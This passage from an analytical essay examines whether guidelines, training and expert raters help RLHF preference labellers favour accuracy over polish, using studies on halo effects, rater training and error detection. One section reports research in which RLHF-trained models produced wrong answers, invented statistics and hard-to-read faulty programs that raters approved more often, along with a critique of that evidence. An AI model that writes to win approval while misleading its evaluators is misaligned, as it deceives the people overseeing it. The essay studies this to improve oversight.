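The crowd marked about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did in answers with no instruction on tone, and less than a tenth as many in assertive answers. The researchers' sample had only 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five versions of the hidden instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is too large to be explained by the small sample.

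Most raters probably did little checking. The median rater earned over £13 an hour at £0.60 per pair, which leaves less than 2.8 minutes to read a prompt and two answers and check both for seven types of error. But too little time to search online can't be the whole explanation, because the raters also marked too few unfaithful statements, which can be found by rereading the request.

The way Hosking and colleagues combined the marks understates how often individual raters noticed errors. An answer counted as wrong if most of its raters marked it as wrong, and a tie counted as half. If each of four raters independently has a 0.3 probability of noticing an error, and nobody marks a correct answer as wrong, the chance that three or four notice it is 0.084 and the chance that exactly two do is 0.265. The combined rate is 0.084 + 0.265 / 2, or about 22%. That is close to the 21% in the table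 for answers with no instruction on tone (4.3 divided by 20.3), so individual raters may have noticed about 30% of the errors in those answers. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 18% for assertive answers. False alarms would lower both estimates.

These are poor results for people whose whole task was to find errors. A rater who is only choosing the better of two answers has less reason to check anything. But everyone who marked errors was asked to look facts up, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have done even worse without that instruction.

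A guideline could make checking harder to skip by requiring a link or quotation for each disputed claim. Mercor asks only for a written explanation of each ranking that mentions any trade-off between accuracy and the other criteria. Such explanations may not reveal much about how the rater chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped raters' recorded preferences, and the raters did not notice. People who accept the opposite of their own choice could presumably also write a plausible defence of it. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which supports using a checklist beforehand rather than asking for an explanation afterward.

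### Wording, discretion and purpose

Small changes in wording can affect people's judgements, which is some reason to expect the wording of a guideline to matter too. In *Position*, a paper on whether preference labels reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to rate, from 1 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer each prompt in two pairs. The prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

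This average is hard to reconcile with another of the survey's results. Only two participants (about 13%) changed their rating by 15 points or more on either pair. Even if the other 13 had all moved by almost 15 points in the same direction, those two would have had to move by more than 35 points on average to produce a mean shift of 17.7, which is possible but unlikely. The researchers also varied the prompts, not the instructions for judging them, so the survey provides little evidence about guidelines.

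Their analysis of PluriHarms, an existing dataset in which people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, is more informative. About 90 to 100 people rated both prompts in each of three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did so, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. New wording can therefore change many individual ratings with or without changing the average. If many labels change after a developer rewrites a guideline, that alone doesn't show that they changed in the intended direction.

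Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that raters can interpret the same word differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each might judge consistently, so asking them to repeat their ratings would not expose the difference. A guideline can reduce it by defining the word. Written instructions may work best on this kind of disagreement, because a rater who has merely misunderstood the task has no reason to resist the correction.

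Definitions still leave raters a good deal to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls raters' latitude in choosing the better answer "alignment discretion" and compares them with judges, who also have to apply broad principles to particular cases. Its example is a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing needless anxiety. Raters who accept all three aims can still choose different answers if they prioritize the aims differently.

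Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion in HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. They concluded that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily, going against the principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) highlights their finding that the principle that takes priority in practice varies between datasets and between raters. A developer can't assume that raters given a list of principles will rank them the same way.

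Ranking the principles by priority would remove some of this discretion, but only where raters can see that two principles conflict. HH-RLHF workers had little guidance of this kind, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would have chosen under a firm rule.

Raters' choices may also depend on what they think those choices will be used for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People who knew that their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though rejecting them cost money. They seem to have wanted the AI to learn fairness.

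By analogy with the ultimatum game, raters who think of themselves as teaching a model might be stricter about false statements than people picking a personal favourite. Current guidelines don't always encourage this attitude. Mercor's sample explains that the data will be used to align a model, but it describes the aim as finding out which answers people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Adding a sentence about the purpose of the labels would be easy to test, but the analogy could easily fail because the ultimatum game involves neither accuracy nor polish.

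### The missing experiment

A proper test would assign raters to guidelines at random and show every group the same counterfactual pairs. One group would be asked only to choose the better answer, and would also read neutral text about the interface so that all groups read about the same amount. Of the other four groups, one would be told to ignore length, one to put accuracy first, one to use a checklist and one to fact-check the answers. The experimenters would randomise which answer appears first. They would also record how long each judgement takes, because a checklist might work only by slowing people down.

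Interpreting the results requires four kinds of answer pairs. If two answers make the same claims at different lengths, the choice between them measures how much weight raters give to style. If they match in length and tone but one contains a planted falsehood, the choice reflects both how much raters value accuracy and how often they miss errors. Pairs with a plain, correct answer and a polished, wrong one test whether the guidelines correct the bias toward style. In the fourth kind, the longer answer contains extra information that the user needs. If a guideline makes raters reject these longer answers, it has replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

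After each choice, raters would say which answer they thought was more accurate and mark any errors they had noticed. This would separate raters who value style from raters misled by it. The questions have to come after the choice, because otherwise every group would in effect have a checklist.

Suppose raters without a guideline choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, about the share that the more heavily formatted answer wins in Arena votes. A perfect guideline would bring this down to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly this many independent labels:

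n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 per group is a sensible target. Comparing four guidelines with the control group creates four chances of a false positive, and a standard correction raises the target to about 550 per group.

Raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 judgements and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). Agreement was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

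If each rater has a stable preference on every pair but departs from it with probability e each time they judge, the chance that two of their judgements of a pair agree is (1 − e)² + e². This equals 0.68 when e is 0.2, so on this model one label in five goes against the rater's own stable preference. With 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is wider still because only ten people took part. A switch to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so outright reversals may be less common. Preferences about personal information may be more or less stable than preferences about length.

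Noise of this size makes a real bias look smaller. If the stable preferences favour the longer answer in a share s of pairs, the labels favour it in a share 0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s), or 0.2 + 0.6 × s. A true share of 60% would appear as 56%, while 50% would still appear as 50%. Detecting the fall from 56% to 50% takes about 1,080 labels per group. The figure of 390 is right only if 60% is the share in the noisy labels. A pilot study of the control group would show which figure applies.

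Labels from one rater aren't independent either, since someone who likes long answers will keep choosing them. If each rater judges m pairs and choices by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number of labels rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,130 labels instead of 390, which takes 57 raters. Recruiting more raters is better than giving each one more pairs, because the guideline differs between raters rather than between pairs.

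Subtler biases are much harder to test this way, because detecting a fall from 52% to 50% would take about 9,800 independent labels per group. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that raters' preferences for individual words may be so slight that a test with paired texts would need an extraordinarily high number of ratings. Testing for a ten-point preference for length is quite feasible. If five groups each provided 1,130 labels for each of the four kinds of pair, the total would be about 22,600 labels, less than a seventh of the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF.

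## Can training teach raters to discount polish?

Training can change how people judge, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes raters of chat answers discount polish. Much of the evidence comes from research on how people rate each other's work, where warning raters about a bias did little, and teaching them to avoid a suspicious pattern in their ratings sometimes made them less accurate. Practice on examples with known scores worked better. Continuing feedback from researchers also looks promising, though the language projects that used it had no fair control group.

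### Warnings about the halo effect

In the halo effect, an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one interview, and cold and distant in the other. 118 undergraduates then evaluated him. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. A rater who takes polished prose as evidence of accuracy makes a similar mistake.

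Instructions to ignore overall impressions are more than a century old. Thorndike (1920) examined ratings of army officers by raters who were told to consider one quality at a time, "totally disregarding all the others". The ratings of different qualities were still more closely related than he thought plausible, so this instruction, which is much like "ignore length", doesn't seem to have worked.

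Explaining the bias didn't remove it either. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981), in *The Halo Effect Revisited*, told some students about the halo effect before they watched the warm or the cold instructor, and the effect persisted, probably because the students couldn't tell how much their general impression had influenced each judgement. Someone who finds an accent irritating, for example, experiences this as a fact about the accent, even when it comes from disliking the speaker.

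Warnings about persuasion have had more mixed effects. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), which reports two meta-analyses, found that people who expected a persuasive message generally resisted it once they received it, by strengthening their own views. On topics that mattered less to them, however, a warning could move them towards the message before it arrived. The resistance is more relevant here because raters judge an answer after reading it. But it depends on having a view to defend, and raters don't have one on a fact they know nothing about, such as when a bridge opened.

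To correct for a bias, raters have to notice its influence, know its direction and estimate its size. A warning that people overrate long answers gives raters only the direction. In a 1994 review quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke found that making people aware of a bias eliminated it in some studies and had no effect in others, while in still others people corrected too little or too much.

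Their main example of over-correction involves priming, where an earlier task brings an idea to mind and so affects a later judgement. People who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) describe earlier work in which this reversal occurred when people saw the information as separate from the person they were judging and as a possible source of bias. A warning about polish encourages raters to see polish the same way.

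### When avoiding one pattern creates another

Over-correction would make the style weight negative. Suppose a rater has an accuracy weight of 0.6 and a style weight of 0.4, so they choose the longer of two equally accurate answers about 60% of the time. After a warning, they start marking long answers down, and their style weight becomes −0.4. The table shows how often they would pick the correct answer when the two answers differ by one unit in both accuracy and length.

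| Style weight | When the longer answer is correct | When the shorter answer is correct | Overall, if the longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no warning) | 73% | 55% | 68% |
| 0 (exact correction) | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| −0.4 (over-correction) | 55% | 73% | 60% |

A trainer who tested the rater only on pairs with a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one would mistake the over-correction for success. The rater's score on those pairs would rise from 55% to 73%, more than it would with an exact correction. To see the harm, the trainer would also have to test pairs where the longer answer is correct.

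The last column shows that even an exact correction can reduce the number of correct labels, because length was a useful clue in those pairs. A developer might still accept this loss, because a chat model can learn during reinforcement learning to make its answers longer without making them more accurate, and then length is no longer a useful clue.

Psychologists encountered a similar problem in rater error training, which teaches people to avoid common rating errors. Trainers often showed raters a distribution of scores and explained what was wrong with it. They treated similar scores for an employee on every quality as a sign of halo, and high scores for nearly everyone as leniency. Raters learned to spread their scores out, even though some employees deserve high scores for every quality.

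The training didn't even reliably reduce these patterns. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) reviews one programme in which 90-minute discussions reduced leniency and another in which two-hour discussions failed to reduce halo. Workshops where people practised on videotaped employees worked more consistently. But most of these studies measured only the pattern of the ratings and assumed that fewer suspicious patterns meant more accurate ratings.

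To test this assumption, researchers needed performances with known scores. For *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) filmed actors performing two jobs from scripts that set how well they did each part. According to Pulakos, the training reduced halo but didn't improve accuracy. In *Effects of Rater Training: Creating New Response Sets and Decreasing Accuracy*, Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that trained raters showed less halo and leniency than untrained ones but were also less accurate. They concluded that training had created new response sets, which are habits of answering in a certain way whatever the case.

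Pulakos also cites an estimate from four studies that halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.28. Ratings with more halo were slightly more accurate, the opposite of what error training assumed. This weak relationship makes sense if people's good qualities tend to go together, as polish and accuracy may in chat answers.

A developer could repeat this mistake by pushing each rater to choose the longer answer half the time. Where longer answers are more often correct, that would train raters to make errors.

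Raters may also be slow to learn how strongly two qualities are correlated in the cases they see. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlation between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences in the true correlation reliably changed the correlation in their ratings. The results also suggested that people overestimate the correlation only when the true one is small. If this applies to text, polish will mislead raters most when nearly every answer is fluent and fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, which may be close to the case for current chat models.

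### Teaching a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters to recognize different levels of performance, whereas error training teaches them what their ratings should look like. The trainer defines each quality, gives examples of good, average and poor work, and has raters score practice cases. The raters then compare their scores with experts' scores and discuss the differences.

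Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. The accuracy training taught people to use the rating scale and directed their attention to the behaviour they would evaluate. It made their ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but didn't affect accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training. A developer could therefore make a good training course worse by adding a warning about length.

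Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of many such experiments on four kinds of training: error training, frame-of-reference training, training in the qualities on the rating form, and training in observing behaviour. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by about 0.83 standard deviations on average, so the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

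Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller average gain of about 0.5 standard deviations. At that size, the average trained rater does better than about 69% of untrained ones, which is still a substantial effect for a short course. Part of the gain could come from practice and feedback rather than the shared standard, because many control groups received no comparable practice.

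Roch and colleagues found that the gain depended on the measure of accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores and the true ones. Giving every employee two points too many doesn't change this correlation. This is encouraging for preference labels, because a rater who is too generous to both answers can still choose the right one.

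The other measure that improved most was behavioural accuracy, or how well raters register what the person did. Pulakos had argued that people notice and remember more when they know what to look for. She describes an experiment in which students listened to a different list of digits in each ear and tapped the desk whenever they heard a letter. They caught about 80% of the letters in the ear they were told to attend to and about 23% in the other. Woehr (1994) pursued the same idea with performance ratings in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, and trained participants again rated more accurately.

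A detailed form may not be enough to direct raters' attention this way. Pulakos notes that rating scales with written examples of good and bad behaviour had not consistently outperformed simpler scales. She suggests that raters keep using their own familiar categories unless they practise with the new ones. Raters may do the same with checklists like Hosking and colleagues', even if the researchers are right that looking for errors primes people to give them more weight.

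A frame-of-reference course for preference labels could use the same mixture of answer pairs that a proper test of guidelines needs, once experts had checked them. After each choice, raters would see which answer the experts chose and why. The mixture matters because a course that used only polished, wrong answers would amount to error training and teach raters to distrust polish everywhere.

It is uncertain how well the results on performance ratings would carry over to chat answers. The people in those experiments could see the behaviour that determined the true score. Raters may read a wrong date in a chat answer without knowing it is wrong, and learning a shared standard doesn't give them the correct date.

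### A game with a known best answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how training affects preference labels themselves, although their participants compared moves in a game. In the game, a vehicle drives across a grid to make a delivery. Each move loses one point on ordinary road and two on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants learned these rules by playing, then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

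The researchers tried to make people judge paths by one of two standards. Partial return is the number of points collected along the path, and regret is how far the path falls short of the best possible play. The two standards can give different rankings. For example, a path that collects a coin while driving away from the destination may have more points so far but also more regret.

They used three methods, each with a control group and random assignment:

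- They showed people each path's points or regret, without telling them to use the figure.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two and to choose by it, with worked examples and feedback on practice pairs.
- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for points, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

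In a fourth experiment, people were trained in the delivery game and then judged paths in a space-themed game with different rewards. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each standard.

| Method | Standard | People (method/control) | Control | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure shown | Points | 39/42 | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Figure shown | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Points | 10/10 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
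| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10/10 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changed question | Points | 9/9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Changed question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report statistically significant shifts in every row except the two where the figure fell slightly. The training worked even when people didn't fully accept the standard. Those who learned to judge by points rated their agreement with that standard at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. Raters who like polish may therefore be able to follow a developer's guideline not to reward it, even if they wouldn't have chosen that rule.

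The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, so their results reflect both the training and the question. People trained on points, for example, had to say which path had the highest "score so far". In the separate experiment, changing the question alone raised agreement with the points standard by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 22 for training and a changed question together. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the question may account for a good part of the training effect.

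The groups were also very small, and the significance tests treated each choice as independent, although each person made about 50. If choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier calculation for chat raters, 500 choices from ten people carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. On that assumption, both training effects for points would remain clear, but the 6.6-point training effect for regret and the effect of the changed question on points would no longer be significant.

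Exclusions make the comparison less reliable. Across the first training experiment and the main question experiment, the researchers removed 52 of 109 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, and recruited replacements where they could. In the training experiment, they removed nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 who learned about regret. Random assignment guarantees similar groups only if the researchers keep nearly everyone. The results also describe only people who passed a comprehension test, though a company could reasonably screen its raters the same way.

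The new game is the closest of these experiments to real rater training, since raters have to apply what they learned to questions they haven't seen. The simple standard, points, transferred well, but the harder one, regret, didn't transfer at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. People trained on regret found it harder to focus than people trained on points (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they were taught (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). They agreed more with their standard (6.6 against 4.8), so reluctance is a poor explanation. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already followed regret in 73% of its choices.

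Accuracy in text is probably more like regret than like points, because a rater can count words or headings at a glance but has to work to find out whether a claim is true. If the pattern holds, raters will learn "don't reward length" more easily than "choose the more accurate answer", and the easier rule is the one that could lead them to over-correct.

In another follow-up, some squares sent the vehicle to a random place, and the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. This significantly shifted people's answers towards regret, which was not the standard the researchers had intended. A developer who rewrites a question should therefore check whether the new wording has other effects.

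When raters followed a standard more closely, their labels didn't always produce a better reward function. The researchers fitted a reward function to each set of labels and tested the resulting behaviour. Training people on regret helped, but training them on points in the original game gave comparatively poor results. The researchers attribute the poor results to a limit on what can be inferred from labels based on points.

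Because the game's rewards are known, researchers can calculate the right label for every pair and measure how often people choose it. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that training can change how much weight people give to things they can see. It can't show whether training helps raters find errors, because everything that determined the score was on the screen. It also can't show whether people can set aside an attractive style, since neither path was better written.

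### Short courses and continuing feedback in language work

A short course may not help raters judge text if there is no reliable sign to teach them. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people whether a person or a machine had written various stories, news articles and recipes. Without training, people did no better than chance on text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. Other participants first received detailed instructions, annotated examples, or pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Their accuracy rose to 55% at most and did not improve significantly across the three kinds of text.

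The study had an untrained control group, so it is better evidence than most language projects provide. But recognising machine text is a different task from judging accuracy. GPT-3 wrote so fluently that there may have been few visible signs to learn, whereas someone training raters to judge accuracy can tell them exactly which kinds of claims to check. The study gives reason not to expect much from a few minutes of instruction, but it is weaker evidence about a long course.

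OpenAI's early work on summaries is the best-known case for closer supervision. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisation models on about 60,000 human comparisons, and the models learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters liked the results, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple shortcuts. Copied sentences are usually fluent and faithful, so a rater could approve them without checking whether they covered the main points.

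Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) said in the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, that the earlier raters had judged summaries to be good when the researchers thought them fairly poor. They therefore worked much more closely with their own raters, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and providing regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

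The raters matched the researchers' judgement about as well as another researcher would, which is impressive. But there was no control group, and the second project also changed the model and the way it collected comparisons. The feedback may have caused the improvement, or the researchers may have recruited and kept better raters. Agreement with researchers also can't reveal errors that the researchers overlook.

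A more recent study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025), did compare two feedback arrangements, following two groups at IBM for about a year. Both groups wrote conversations for testing chat models that answer from retrieved documents. They asked questions, marked which passages were relevant, and edited the model's answers for accuracy and completeness. This takes more writing than labeling preferences, but the editing requires a similar skill, since people have to notice where a readable answer departs from its source.

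One group of annotators worked for the same organisation as the researchers and could talk to them directly. The other worked for an outside annotation service, and received instructions and feedback through an intermediary. The group with direct contact spent more time on the task and produced higher-quality conversations, but fewer of them and with less variety.

The outside group isn't a proper control, because the groups differed in more than feedback. The internal workers earned an hourly wage, while the outside workers were paid per task and so had a reason to rush, which could explain some of the difference in quality and quantity. To isolate the effect of feedback, a developer could randomly assign workers from the same service, on the same pay, to direct or indirect contact with the researchers. If the workers labelled pairs that experts had already checked, including some where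 the longer answer was correct, the developer could also tell whether feedback had made them more accurate or just suspicious of long answers.

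## Can a rater who follows the guideline still miss the error?

A rater can follow a guideline perfectly and still choose the wrong answer. The guideline can change how heavily an error counts, but it doesn't give the rater the knowledge to spot one. Take a rater who gives polish no weight at all and accuracy a weight of 1.2, twice the weight in the first bridge example. In each pair one answer contains a false statement, which the rater notices only 20% of the time. When they notice it, they choose the correct answer with probability σ(1.2), or about 0.77. Otherwise the two answers seem equally accurate and the choice is a coin toss. The correct answer wins about 55% of the time:

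0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

A detection rate of 20% is not too pessimistic. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers marked 4.3% of ordinary answers as factually wrong, while the researchers marked 20.3%. The table shows how often the same rater would choose the correct answer with other accuracy weights and detection rates.

| Accuracy weight | Notices 20% of errors | Notices 60% | Notices all |
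|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 66% | 77% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 75% | 92% |
| Always rejects a known error | 60% | 80% | 100% |

If this rater notices 20% of errors, doubling the accuracy weight from 1.2 to 2.4 gains them only three points. Noticing 60% of errors gains 11 points at the original weight.

The coin toss is also a generous assumption. A rater may take polish as evidence of accuracy. If a polished answer seems 0.4 more accurate to them whenever they miss its error, they choose the correct answer only 46% of the time. Doubling the accuracy weight lowers this to 40%, as it also made the result worse for the misled rater in the bridge example.

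Raters can also see errors that aren't there. Let h be the chance that a rater notices the error in the wrong answer, and f the chance that they wrongly believe the correct answer contains one. Suppose these are independent, and the rater rejects whichever answer seems to have an error, tossing a coin if both do or neither does. The chance of choosing the correct answer is then:

h × (1 − f) + ½ × [h × f + (1 − h) × (1 − f)] = ½ + (h − f) / 2

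Help with finding errors therefore improves the labels only if it raises h by more than it raises f. A tool that made raters 20 percentage points more likely to suspect any answer, right or wrong, would not improve the labels.

### Raters paid to be right

The clearest evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues left little room for taste by asking people only whether a model's answer was correct and paying them more when they judged correctly.

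The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each saw a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the answer a model chose, with an argument for it. They had three minutes to judge the answer, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write tests and run the code, and they earned between $1 and $9 depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

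The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF, without telling the raters which were which. RLHF barely made the answers more correct. The table gives percentages. Its middle columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All judgements that were mistaken, before | All judgements that were mistaken, after |
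|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Less effort doesn't explain the rise. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After RLHF, the raters in the first row did worse than chance.

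One rater's comments show that they agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its statistics, which the model had invented. After RLHF, wrong programs tended to be harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but raters could easily find the fault only in the earlier program.

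The readers had three minutes for 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. So they had to search for relevant lines and trust the argument for the rest. Raters on a real project might have more time or shorter texts, and would probably catch more errors.

The training half of the study is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code for the reading task cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. A model trained this way learns to sound right because it can't learn which answers are right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer base model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the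 Chatbot Arena setting and didn't repeat the human study. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that such truncation is common in RLHF software and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

This criticism is a good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF raises approval of wrong answers by 18 to 24 points, but it matters less for what raters can detect. The raters had the passages, although the reward models didn't, and they still approved these wrong answers, however the model had learned to write them. Even before RLHF, careful people with a financial reason to be accurate approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers.

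### Programmers who could check

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave raters more freedom to check answers. In the final version, published in 2024, twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones to questions from Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look up the same question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each covered about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

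The 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. All 12 had tested code from at least one answer, and seven said they had looked up unfamiliar terms and concepts. Ten named correctness as the main reason for their preferences, so few of them needed a guideline to tell them that accuracy matters. Seven said that logical explanations and readable, thorough solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but with only 12 participants they could easily have overlooked a moderate link.

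The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. That figure is high partly because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. If the programmers reached each question about equally often, about 35 of the 56 pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer. They preferred the wrong answer in about 15 of these pairs and the human answer in the other 20, or 57%. This is little better than the rater who notices one error in five, even though the programmers recognised 61% of wrong answers. Some may have known about an error and liked the answer anyway, and others may have wrongly suspected the human answer, but the numbers are too small to tell. The ChatGPT answers also came from GPT-3.5, which made more obvious mistakes than current models do.

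### Expert raters

Of the measures discussed here, hiring better raters improved error detection the most. *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people judge long summaries, tested candidate raters on summaries with planted errors. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, compared with 62% for Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had the site's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating of at least 90%. The freelancers also agreed with each other far more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

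If half the summaries contained an error, the formula above applies directly, so an accuracy of 62% means that h exceeded f by 24 points, and 90% means that it did so by 80. The freelancers may have read more closely without knowing more about the subject, because a careful reader can find an unfaithful statement by comparing a summary with its source. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones models make on their own.

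Factual errors are harder to catch because the text may not reveal them. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy alone, short answers with several major factual errors had an Elo score of 955 and correct short answers had 963, which means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts found factual errors much more reliably, though they missed some. But when judging helpfulness, they preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd workers did. Hiring experts may therefore raise both the detection rate and the style weight, so a developer would still need a guideline for the style weight.

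In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied how experts explain their choices. They hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. One specialist rejected an answer about blood clots partly because it wrongly said that blood thinners break clots down. A rater without medical knowledge would have no reason to look this up.

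The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowd workers on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The specialists mentioned factuality in 36 and the crowd workers in 20. Specialists also treated completeness as decisive twice as often (12 against 6), while the crowd workers, who liked short, direct answers, more often cited conciseness and specific details.

This comparison probably overstates the difference. The specialists' explanations were about three times as long, so they had more room to mention everything. The two groups also judged different questions. Nobody checked the answers independently, so the study can't show how many more errors the specialists caught.

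Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. Specialists in the same field also often disagreed, with kappas from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues think the specialists valued qualities such as completeness and factuality differently. A guideline can settle such disagreements, so it may be more useful to experts than to raters who can't see the errors it tells them to penalise.

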